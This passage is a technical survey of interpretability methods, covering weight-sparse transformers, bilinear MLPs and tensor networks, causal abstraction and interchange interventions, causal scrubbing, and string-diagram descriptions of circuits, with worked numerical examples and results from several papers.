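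They report a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders achieve under standard training, with comparable interpretability. They also report less feature splitting, in which a general feature breaks into many narrow ones. Ameisen and colleagues had seen this splitting in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completed 12 prompts with "during", no single feature was active on all of them.

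The method's developers made these comparisons on one small model. Since the pieces add up to the real weights, the explanation can't rely on functions that the model doesn't contain. But the method learns how to divide the weights, and for a language model there is no known correct division to check the result against.

### Training a model that is easier to read

One can train a model whose parts have few connections, instead of taking an ordinary model apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

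They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. A node is a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head or the residual stream, and an edge is one nonzero weight. For each task, they removed as many nodes as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, replacing each removed node's activation with its average. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

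The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single mark. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type. In the terms used for pairs of heads, the MLP block composes with the head's keys and values through different neurons, which keeps the QK and OV circuits separate. The two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the model, including the 9 in the circuit.

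A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An early head attends evenly to all earlier tokens, which gives the average number of opening brackets per token. A later head checks whether this average is above a threshold. From this, the researchers predicted when the model would fail. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, while a flat list of that length has 0.1. If the nested list has 40 tokens, its average is only 0.05, so the model should close it with one bracket instead of two. The model did make this mistake on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list caused the model to close the list with two brackets instead of one.

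That prediction is good evidence for the explanation because it concerns inputs the researchers had not used to find the circuit. But they chose the three circuits they studied by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. The bracket circuit is already less tidy, as its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model.

The objection about replacements doesn't apply here, since the circuit belongs to the model under study. But nobody would use such a model for anything other than study. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

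They have therefore started to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, using learned maps called bridges to translate activations between the two at every layer. In a four-layer pair, they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. A bridged sparse model is a replacement for the ordinary one, so researchers again need to test whether it works in the same way.

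*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether single weights have a meaning in these models. It covers one of the Python models, a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories, and, for comparison, the ordinary model Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in the ordinary ones.

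## Can the nonlinear parts be brought into the algebra?

Weight-sparse training makes a model easier to interpret by removing most of its connections. Some researchers have instead changed the model's nonlinear functions so that they can multiply the model out once and use the result for every input.

The nonlinear parts of a standard transformer can't be brought into the algebra, because path expansion requires every step to be linear, and softmax, layer normalisation and activation functions such as GeLU are not.

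Analysts can make all the nonlinear steps linear by fixing them at the values they take on one text, as with frozen attention patterns. *TensorLens* (2026) describes how to do this for a whole unmodified transformer. The result is a single linear operator that relates every coordinate at every input position to every coordinate at every output position. But each text has its own operator, so analysts can't use it to predict what the model would do with a text they haven't run through it.

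Layer normalisation may be the easiest of these obstacles to remove. Analysts usually freeze its scale, as *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) notes, but a little more training can make this unnecessary. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and Khara (2025) removed layer normalisation from every GPT-2 model but kept the softmax and the activation functions. The loss of the largest model, GPT-2 XL, rose by only 0.03.

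### Replacing the activation function with multiplication

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed using MLP blocks whose only nonlinear step is multiplication. A bilinear layer computes

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. An output matrix then maps the result back to the residual stream. Many current models already use a close relative called SwiGLU, which applies a smooth activation function to one of the two factors before multiplying.

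If w and v are the rows of W and V that belong to one neuron, its output is

(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x

This is a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products of two input coordinates. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, the output depends only on the sum of entries (i, j) and (j, i) of wvᵀ, so replacing wvᵀ with the symmetric matrix Q = ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ) doesn't change any output. An output direction that combines several neurons also has a symmetric matrix, which is the weighted sum of the neurons' symmetric matrices.

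A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ_i and perpendicular eigenvectors u_i, so

xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (u_i·x)²

Each eigenvector contributes separately, and no products between different eigenvectors remain.

Take a neuron that computes x₁x₂, with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Its symmetric matrix has 0 on the diagonal and ½ in the other two places. The eigenvalues are +½, with an eigenvector along x₁ + x₂, and −½, with an eigenvector along x₁ − x₂. Scaling the eigenvectors to length one gives

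x₁x₂ = ½ · (x₁ + x₂)²/2 − ½ · (x₁ − x₂)²/2

For x = (3, 1), this is 4 − 1 = 3. For x = (1, 0), it is ¼ − ¼ = 0. When only one input is nonzero, the two eigenvectors' contributions cancel, so the neuron works like an AND gate for inputs of 0 and 1.

Bilinear layers also make it possible to follow paths through an MLP block. If two heads write s and t, the layer computes

(s + t)ᵀQ(s + t) = sᵀQs + 2sᵀQt + tᵀQt

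The middle term is the joint effect of the two heads. A ReLU neuron has no such fixed term, which is why transcoders have to replace the block. The drawback is that the expansion has a term for every pair of sources as well as for each single source. With an embedding and 12 heads feeding the layer, there are 13 single-source terms and 78 pair terms, or 91 in total.

### What the eigenvectors revealed

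Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, began by training image classifiers with one bilinear layer on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. For each class, they computed the eigenvectors of the matrix that produces the class's logit and displayed them as images. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different places, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. Those with negative eigenvalues respond to shapes that count against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right.

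These patterns were stable across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 between the top eigenvectors of different models. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors, without running the model, to design patterns that made the classifier mistake other digits for a 3 when added to an image.

Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a problem with a known answer. A public challenge had asked researchers to find the rule behind a classifier that outputs "True" when an image resembles either a particular "1" or its negative. Earlier solvers needed the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the task and found that a single eigenvector contained the target image. The eigenvector's response is squared, so it also matches the negative. They could not apply the method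 to the challenge's own network because it wasn't bilinear.

Output directions with a clear meaning are harder to find in language models, so Pearce and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders. They describe one hand-picked circuit in a six-layer, 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. In this circuit, an output feature that makes words such as "good" more likely becomes active when a feature for a negation such as "not" occurs together with features for negative words. The output feature's matrix has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. They are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, as they would be for the product x₁x₂. When the feature was active, an estimate of its activation from the two corresponding eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.76 with the true value.

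Pearce and colleagues also examined models with 162 and 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75. But the correlation depends on the autoencoder as well as the model. When they trained autoencoders on the largest model for up to 16 times as long, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the reconstruction error hardly changed. The decomposition of the weights is exact, but interpreting it still requires features learned from data.

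The cost in performance was small. These are the losses of language models with about 30 million parameters, where ReGLU is a variant of SwiGLU that uses ReLU:

| Compared at equal | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

The SwiGLU model needed 6% fewer passes to match the bilinear model's loss, but each pass took longer. All these language models kept softmax attention, so you could multiply out a single MLP block but not the whole model.

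### Stacking layers into a tensor network

A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one, a matrix has two, and the weights of a bilinear layer have three, one for the output and two for the inputs it multiplies. A tensor network builds a large tensor from smaller ones that share indices, by multiplying their entries and summing over each shared index. The matrix product, (AB)_ik = Σ_j A_ij B_jk, is the simplest case.

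If one bilinear layer computes y₁ = x₁x₂ and y₂ = x₃x₄, the next can compute y₁y₂ = x₁x₂x₃x₄. Each layer multiplies pairs of outputs from the layer below, which doubles the polynomial's degree, so L layers reach degree 2^L. Adding a constant input of 1 lets the network include lower-degree terms too.

The full table for a degree-four polynomial in four inputs has 4⁴ = 256 entries, but the two layers in the example need only 20 weights, 16 in the first and 4 in the second. The saving grows quickly with the size of the network. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer network of width 256 to read house numbers in photographs. Its full tensor would have about 18 quintillion entries (256⁸) for each output, while the W and V matrices of its three layers together have about 393,000.

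The factored form is useful only if one can also analyse the network without expanding it. Dooms and colleagues do this with a version of the singular value decomposition that covers all layers together:

1. Working up from the input, rewrite each layer so that its output directions are perpendicular and equally scaled, and move whatever is left over into the next layer.
2. Working down from the output, find the directions between each pair of layers that matter most to the final result.
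3. Remove the weakest directions.

For width h, the computation grows as L · h⁴, so it increases only in proportion to depth.

When Dooms and colleagues decomposed each layer separately, the four spaces between layers seemed to use about 83, 166, 101 and 229 dimensions. Decomposing the whole network jointly reduced these estimates to 2, 3, 13 and 6. They could remove about 70% of the dimensions without reducing the network's accuracy, which was roughly 85%.

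The network may have been an easy case, though. In its first two layers, products with the constant input made up about 90% of the weights' norm, so those layers were almost linear and most of the multiplication happened in the last one. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to contain interactions across layers that are harder to interpret. In their comparison, the accuracy was 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks at every depth, although they describe it as equal.

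### Attention without softmax

To make a whole transformer polynomial, one also has to replace the softmax. Bilinear attention gives each head two sets of queries and keys and multiplies the two scores:

A_ij = (q_i·k_j)(q′_i·k′_j)

Together with the value vector, this makes five factors that depend on the residual stream, so one layer has degree 5 and two layers have degree 25. The attention weights can now be negative and no longer have to sum to one. A head whose query is zero attends to nothing, which a softmax head cannot do.

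Riggs (2026), in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, trained four language models of about 500 million parameters, one for each combination of softmax or bilinear attention with SwiGLU or bilinear layers. The model with both bilinear attention and bilinear layers needed about 4% more batches of text to reach the same loss. Allowing for differences in speed and tuning, Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. Bilinear attention also used about 10% more parameters, and smaller models did much worse with it. The models still normalised their queries and keys, which doesn't fit into a tensor network, so even the model with both bilinear components was not polynomial throughout.

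Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, used the algebra to compare networks by their weights. For two bilinear neurons with weights w, v and w′, v′, the overlap of their symmetric matrices is

½[(w·w′)(v·v′) + (w·v′)(v·w′)]

Computing this for all pairs of neurons in the first layer gives a table G. In the next layer, wᵀGw′ replaces w·w′, and so on up to the output. Dividing the final overlap by the product of the norms of the two networks' tensors gives a cosine similarity called tensor similarity. The calculation doesn't require writing out the full tensor or choosing test inputs.

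A test of tensor similarity used a backdoor, a hidden rule that made a one-layer image classifier label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. Each measure's score reflects how sharply it separated versions of the model from before and after the backdoor training. Comparing outputs on normal images scored 0.09, and comparing raw weights scored 0.15. Tensor similarity scored 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond scored 0.62, but that requires knowing the trigger.

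For deep networks, a similarity of 1 means that two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor, but networks that compute the same function can score below 1. For example, one network might compute (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) and another (x₁x₃)(x₂x₄). The functions are equal, but no first-layer neuron in one network overlaps with any in the other, so G is zero and the layer-by-layer calculation gives a similarity of 0. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain that accounting for every reordering of the inputs would require the full tensor, so they account only for reorderings within each layer.

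### Exact answers about unusual models

The circuits of a bilinear network, like those of a weight-sparse one, belong to the model under study, and the algebra describes them exactly. *Reading Why* (2026) gives some evidence that this exactness is useful. It divides a small polynomial text model's score among the input words by averaging gradients, as EAP-IG does for edges. For a polynomial, one can compute this average exactly. Putting GeLU back into the MLP layers left accuracy about the same, but the words' shares no longer added up to the score. The top-ranked word changed the answer in 27% of pairs, down from 45%, and the five lowest-ranked words changed it in 11%, up from 2%.

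Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that people use ordinary models rather than polynomial ones. They argue that polynomial models would still be useful for testing methods even if they never matched ordinary ones.

An existing model can also be converted. SwiGLU contains the function x · sigmoid(βx), which becomes linear when β is 0. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β to 0 in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, while training it on 400 million tokens. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained the same way with β unchanged, and the gap was still shrinking. But TinyLlama kept its softmax, as did the GPT-2 models without layer normalisation. Further training can also change how a model does a task, so a circuit in the converted model might not exist in the original.

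Some of the algebra applies to unmodified models. Before the softmax, an attention score is a bilinear form, x_iᵀW_QK x_j. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, proved that for typical query and key matrices, the symmetric part of this form has equally many positive and negative eigenvalues, as the form x₁x₂ does. The antisymmetric part also matters, unlike in a bilinear MLP layer, because the query and key usually come from different positions. O'Desky notes that the connection between such properties and what a head does with language is still poorly understood.

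An exact formula can also be hard to read. The language model that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues studied has two layers of bilinear attention, no MLP blocks and 2.9 million parameters. Tensor similarity distinguished stages of its training that other measures did not clearly separate, but the researchers did not trace a circuit in the model. They suggest comparing individual paths through such models as a next step, which would extend the path expansion of Elhage and colleagues to models with MLP blocks.

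## When does a simpler causal model correctly describe a network?

Researchers usually want to describe a network with a short algorithm, such as "find the name that occurs twice and output the other one", rather than an exact formula. But different algorithms can give the same outputs on every input, so matching outputs can't show which one a network uses. In causal abstraction, an experimenter therefore changes intermediate steps in both the network and a proposed algorithm. The algorithm correctly describes the network if the two still agree.

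### Swapping one intermediate value

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that it adds the first two before it adds the third:

S = x + y

output = S + z

To connect this high-level model to the network, the analyst picks a group of neurons that might hold S. An interchange intervention then uses two inputs, here a base (1, 2, 3) and a source (4, 5, 6).

1. Run the high-level model on the source, which gives S = 9.
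2. Run it on the base, but replace S, which would be 3, with 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the source and save the activations of the chosen neurons.
4. Run the network on the base, but give those neurons the saved activations.

If the proposal is right, the network must also answer 12, although the correct sum is 6 for the base and 15 for the source. Steps 3 and 4 are ordinary patching. The high-level model adds an exact prediction of the patched network's answer.

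Other answers are informative too. If the rest of the network supplies whatever the chosen neurons don't hold, the possibilities are:

| Network's answer | What the chosen neurons could hold |
|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing that affects the sum |
| 9 | Only one of the three numbers |
| 12 | x + y, but also x + z or y + z |
| 15 | The whole sum |

The answer 12 is ambiguous because each number in the source is 3 larger than the matching number in the base. With the source (4, 5, 7), the proposal still predicts 12, but neurons that held x + z or y + z would produce 13. An analyst therefore needs to test many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output.

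A wrong answer doesn't necessarily refute the algorithm, because the analyst may have picked the wrong neurons. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation of the early methods, which required researchers to guess where to look.

### The general definition

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. An intervention fixes some variables and uses the rules to compute the rest.

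An alignment gives each high-level variable its own group of network variables. The groups can't overlap, and the explanation ignores any network variables left over. For each group, a map converts its activations into a value of the high-level variable. These maps together form τ, which translates a complete state of the network into a state of the high-level model. They also determine ω, which translates interventions. The high-level model H is a constructive abstraction of the network L if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

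τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

Solve gives the values of all variables after the intervention. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and running the high-level model with it. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) expresses this condition in category theory as a natural transformation.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small hand-built network. Its input is four shapes in two pairs, and it should output "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. For example, "triangle, triangle, triangle, square" has one matching pair, so the output is "false". If we replace the result for the first pair with the result from an input whose first pair doesn't match, the output should change to "true".

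In the network, four neurons in the first hidden layer hold the result for one pair, and another four hold the result for the second pair. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. Replacing both results requires one base input and two source inputs, which gives 81³, or 531,441, combinations. The network's output matches the algorithm's for all of them, and also for the interventions that replace only one result.

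Trained networks rarely match a simpler causal model exactly, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction. The analyst chooses how to measure the similarity of two states, which interventions to test and how to summarise the results. Interchange intervention accuracy is one measure of approximate abstraction, and others can use logit differences or KL divergence.

The usual test of a circuit also fits the definition. Its high-level model has only an input, an output and a switch for ablating everything outside the circuit. Passing this test shows that the circuit is enough for the behaviour, but not what its parts compute, because the high-level model has no variables for the intermediate steps.

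### Variables spread over many neurons

A network may not keep S in neurons of its own. Suppose that two neurons hold mixtures of S and z:

h₁ = 0.8 S − 0.6 z

h₂ = 0.6 S + 0.8 z

The next layer recovers the sum as 0.2 h₁ + 1.4 h₂. On the base (1, 2, 3), S and z are both 3, so h₁ is 0.6 and h₂ is 4.2. On the source (4, 5, 6), h₁ is 3.6 and h₂ is 10.2. Swapping only h₁ gives an output of 6.6, and swapping only h₂ gives 14.4. Neither matches the 12 that swapping S alone would give, although the network does compute S.

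The analyst can solve this by making the swap in different coordinates. The mixture is a rotation, so the analyst can undo it, replace S = 3 with S = 9, keep z = 3 and rotate back. The neurons' values are then 5.4 and 7.8, and the output is 12.

Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention. They allow any invertible map in place of the rotation, and each variable it produces can depend on many neurons. The variables must act as separate parts, so the order of setting two different variables doesn't matter, and setting the same variable again overrides its earlier value. Features from sparse autoencoders fit only approximately, because an autoencoder never reconstructs the activations perfectly.

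Researchers use distributed alignment search to find a suitable rotation. It trains an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) so that swapping the chosen coordinates produces the output that the high-level model predicts. In a network trained to compare pairs of shapes, the search found a rotation under which the algorithm was an abstraction of the network, even though inspecting the weights directly reveals no sign of the algorithm.

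Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, applied the search to Pythia language models on the indirect-object task. One of their prompts is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The high-level model's single intermediate variable records the order of the names. Here the order is ABBA because the second person named is the giver, so the answer is the first person, "Juana". If the source sentence has the order ABAB, the intervention should change the answer to "Kristi".

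Interchange intervention accuracy was nearly 100% with an orthogonal map at the middle layer of the fully trained 410-million-parameter model. This fits Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that reversing a position signal makes GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name.

### Resampling what should not matter

An interchange intervention changes an intermediate value and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing instead keeps the intermediate values the same, changes everything else, and checks whether the behaviour persists. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues developed the method in 2022 at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and described it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*.

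To test the proposal about S on the input (1, 2, 3), we give the neurons that supposedly hold S the activations they have on a random input with the same S, such as (0, 3, 8). We give the neurons that supposedly play no part their activations from any random input. If the proposal is right, the output should still be 6. If the neurons for S held only x, the output would be 0 + 2 + 3 = 5. If they held the whole sum, it would be 11.

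In a deeper network, the algorithm works backwards from the output and repeats this at every component:

1. For connections that the hypothesis leaves out, draw an unrelated input and use its activations.
2. For connections that the hypothesis includes, draw an input that gives the relevant high-level variable the same value, and use its activations.
3. Build those activations in the same way, by resampling whatever feeds into them.

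This is a stricter test than ablating everything outside the circuit, because it also resamples the connections inside the circuit. For example, if the key of an induction head depends only on the previous token, the circuit should still work when the rest of the text used to compute that key is replaced.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applied the method to induction in a small language model and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance. According to a reader's notes, *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, the simple account of induction heads recovered only 35% of the performance of a two-layer attention-only model. This rose to 86% when the researchers revised the hypothesis by changing what the queries and values could depend on and letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one. Using path patching, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also found that the simple account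 covers only part of what such heads do.

The score could have risen from 35% to 86% even if the refined hypothesis is wrong about the mechanism, because letting a head depend on more tokens leaves less to resample. If a hypothesis said that every detail of the input matters everywhere, each activation could be replaced only by itself and the score would be perfect. A high score is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis rules out a lot.

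Geiger and colleagues also point out that causal scrubbing never intervenes on the high-level model. It uses that model only to determine which inputs are interchangeable. In the addition example, causal scrubbing would check that the output stays at 6 when S stays at 3, but not that the output becomes 12 when S becomes 9.

### When the map does the computing

An interchange intervention is less informative if the map between the network and the algorithm can do the computation itself. Suppose a network adds y and z first. One layer holds x, y and T = y + z, and the next outputs x + T. This network never adds x and y on their own. But an analyst could define new coordinates:

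S = x + y, z = T − y, and y

Replacing S = 3 with S = 9 in the base (1, 2, 3) leaves z = 3 and y = 2. Converting back gives x = 7 and T = 5, so the network outputs 12. The output matches the wrong algorithm's prediction for every pair of inputs, so that algorithm gets a perfect score. This map is linear but isn't a rotation, and no rotation of the layer would work for all pairs. Distributed alignment search would therefore reject this explanation, but only because it restricts the map to rotations.

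Sutter and colleagues proved that without any restriction, the problem is completely general. Any algorithm for a task is then a distributed abstraction of any network that performs it, for interventions whose values come from actual inputs. The proof makes five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many inputs, as with finite texts.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different hidden states. Sutter and colleagues show that this is almost certain for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding.
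- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output. This can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions help explain why the result is plausible. If every input has its own hidden state, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from the state and compute any variable of the algorithm. After the swap, the inverse map can return a hidden state that produces the required output. The network only has to keep the inputs distinct and turn that state into an answer.

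Such a map might exist without being learnable, so Sutter and colleagues also trained nonlinear maps, using invertible neural networks. They first tested small networks on a version of the shape-matching task with vectors instead of shapes. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply at the third layer, which suggested that the results for the two pairs were easier to locate in earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, and it exceeded 80% even for an untrained network. But accuracy stayed near 50% with every map for an implausible algorithm that copies the first vector and then computes the answer in one step. They attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps.

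The results for language models were more extreme. On the indirect-object task, nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, which shows that a good score can come almost entirely from the map. The maps also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes the network solves the task.

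### Can restrictions on the map solve this?

One reply is to require the map to work on inputs it wasn't trained on. Sutter and colleagues found that accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data. A map that fails on new names has probably memorised the training names instead of finding a general variable for name order. But the map for the untrained models did work on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set would not have exposed the problem.

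Another reply is to allow only linear maps, for which the theorem doesn't hold. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's accuracy began rising around step 3,000 of training, roughly as the model learned the task. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start of training, so the linear result looks much more like a measurement of the model. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map was also sometimes more accurate than the model itself.

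Geiger and colleagues argue against building linearity into the theory, because doing so could rule out meaningful structure. They would treat each choice of map as a hypothesis to test by experiment. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly, so a linear search could miss real variables. The dilemma in their title is that linear maps may be too weak, but there is no principled way to decide how much more powerful a map should be.

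Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, which can learn to compute a property that the network doesn't use. They proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, or reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, but Sutter and colleagues note that these proposals never settled the debate. An untrained network is still a useful control, because if the map scores equally well there, the score is little evidence of what training produced.

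### Several explanations of one network

Even with a suitable map, there may be no single correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions. The networks were small enough to list every candidate explanation. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests on one network, and one algorithm could match different subspaces in that network.

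A two-neuron network shows how two algorithms can both fit. It should answer "true" if exactly one of its inputs, A and B, is 1:

h₁ = ReLU(A + B)

h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1)

answer "true" if h₁ − 2h₂ is above 0.5

One explanation is that the network counts the 1s and checks whether there is exactly one. The count corresponds to both neurons together, so swapping both should give the source's output, and it does. Another explanation is that h₁ represents "A or B", h₂ represents "A and B", and the network outputs "true" when only "A or B" holds. This predicts the result of swapping one neuron alone. For example, if the base is (0, 0) and h₁ comes from (1, 1), "A or B" becomes true while "A and B" stays false. The network computes 2 − 0 = 2 and outputs "true", as predicted. All the other swaps also match this explanation's predictions.

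These explanations are compatible, and the version with "or" and "and" predicts the effects of more interventions. Non-uniqueness is more serious if two explanations make the same predictions on every test so far but would make different predictions for a new input. Nobody can list all candidate explanations of a large language model, so the experiments of Méloux and colleagues don't establish how common this is in such models. But the low overlap that Li and Subramani found between circuits from two search methods shows that the choice of method can matter a lot in them.

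Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that would eliminate some candidate explanations by requiring them to meet several complementary criteria. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose choosing the most concise explanation that is faithful enough. They require the explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct what each explained component does, within a chosen tolerance. Otherwise "a mathematical function" would count as a concise explanation of anything. But they acknowledge that an explanation's complexity depends on the reader's goals and prior knowledge, so two analysts could still prefer different explanations of the same network.

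## What does category theory add to the description of circuits?

Choosing the most concise faithful explanation requires a precise way to write down an explanation's parts and how they fit together. Gauderis and colleagues use category theory for this, the branch of mathematics that studies processes and how they combine. Lorenz and Tull use it to restate causal abstraction. Both groups first separate how a model's parts are connected from what each part computes.

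### One network as a string diagram

The network that adds three numbers first computes S = x + y and then S + z. As a string diagram, it looks like this:

```
x ───┐
     ├──[ add ]── S ──┐
y ───┘                ├──[ add ]── output
z ────────────────────┘
```

Each wire carries one kind of thing, here a number, and each box is a process that turns its inputs into outputs. Only the connections matter, so bending or stretching a wire doesn't change what the diagram means.

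A category consists of objects (the wires) and processes between them, called morphisms (the boxes). Two processes can run in sequence if the first one's output has the type the second one needs. Each object also has an identity process, id, that does nothing. String diagrams belong to monoidal categories, in which processes can also run side by side. The diagram above is add ∘ (add ⊗ id), where ∘ means "after" and ⊗ means "beside".

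So far "add" is only a label. A functor gives it a meaning by assigning a space to every wire and a function to every box, in a way that respects the connections:

F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f)

If the functor assigns the matrix (1 1) to "add", the first step of the diagram becomes the matrix with rows (1 1 0) and (0 0 1). Multiplying the matrices for the two steps gives (1 1 1), which adds all three numbers. If the functor assigns (0.5 0.5) instead, the same diagram averages the numbers with weights 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The functor must give both boxes the same weights because they have the same label, so two layers with different weights need different labels.

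In this example, ⊗ stacks numbers into a longer vector. In the formulas for attention, it stood for the tensor product, which is another way of placing things side by side. With the tensor product, an attention head with a fixed pattern is a pair of boxes on parallel wires, with A on the wire for positions and W_OV on the wire for residual-stream vectors. The rule (A ⊗ B)(C ⊗ D) = AC ⊗ BD, which produces virtual attention heads, needs no calculation in this notation because both sides describe the same drawing, read step by step on the left and wire by wire on the right.

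Path expansion also relies on matrix multiplication distributing over sums. In a diagram, this means a linear box that follows an addition can be moved before it, with a copy on each incoming wire. An MLP block is nonlinear and can't be moved this way, so drawing it as a box doesn't help split it into paths.

### Compositional models

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) defines a compositional model as a diagram of parts together with a functor that assigns each part what it computes. The functor can assign ordinary functions, as in a neural network, or probabilities or quantum processes. Tull and colleagues draw decision trees, causal models and a transformer with a fixed input length as diagrams of this kind.

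Some conclusions follow from the diagram alone. No path leads from z to S in the adding network, so changing z can't change S, whatever the boxes compute. Tull and colleagues call this a no-influence argument. They also describe interventions as surgery on a diagram. To intervene on S, for example, one cuts its wire and attaches a chosen value, such as 9, to the loose end. Rewrite explanations rely on equations between boxes. For example, if the order of the inputs to "add" doesn't matter, swapping x and y can't change the output.

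These arguments are less useful for a transformer. Its diagram shows that later tokens can't influence earlier positions, but otherwise almost every component connects to every component computed after it. Researchers could draw stronger conclusions if they found equations between the trained components.

Even with a diagram, a model is interpretable only if it also has an interpretation, which attaches human terms to its variables and their values. For example, a variable in a model of images might stand for brightness, with 0 as dark and 1 as bright. Tull and colleagues note that attention heads typically have no such meaning in advance, unlike the parts of a decision tree or a causal model. They leave open how to learn models whose parts have such meanings.

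### Simplify first or run first

Suppose we describe the adding network with a simpler model that tracks only whether each number is odd or even. A map τ turns numbers into "odd" or "even". The simpler model H correctly describes the network L if

H ∘ τ = τ ∘ L

The left side means "simplify, then run the high-level model", and the right side means "run the low-level model, then simplify". For the input (3, 5, 6), simplifying first gives odd, odd and even. The high-level model combines odd and odd into even, then even and even into even. Running the network first gives 14, which is also even.

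Many simplifications fail this test. Suppose τ instead labels a number small if it is below 10 and large otherwise. Then 2 + 3 and 6 + 6 both become "small plus small", but the first sum is small and the second is large, so no rule for combining sizes could match the network on both.

Lorenz and Tull require the equation to hold for every query in a set. A query is a question about a model, such as what it outputs for given inputs, or what it would output if S had a chosen value. If we set S to 9 in the network while z is 6, the output is 15. In the simpler model, S is odd and z is even, so the output is odd, which agrees with the network's 15.

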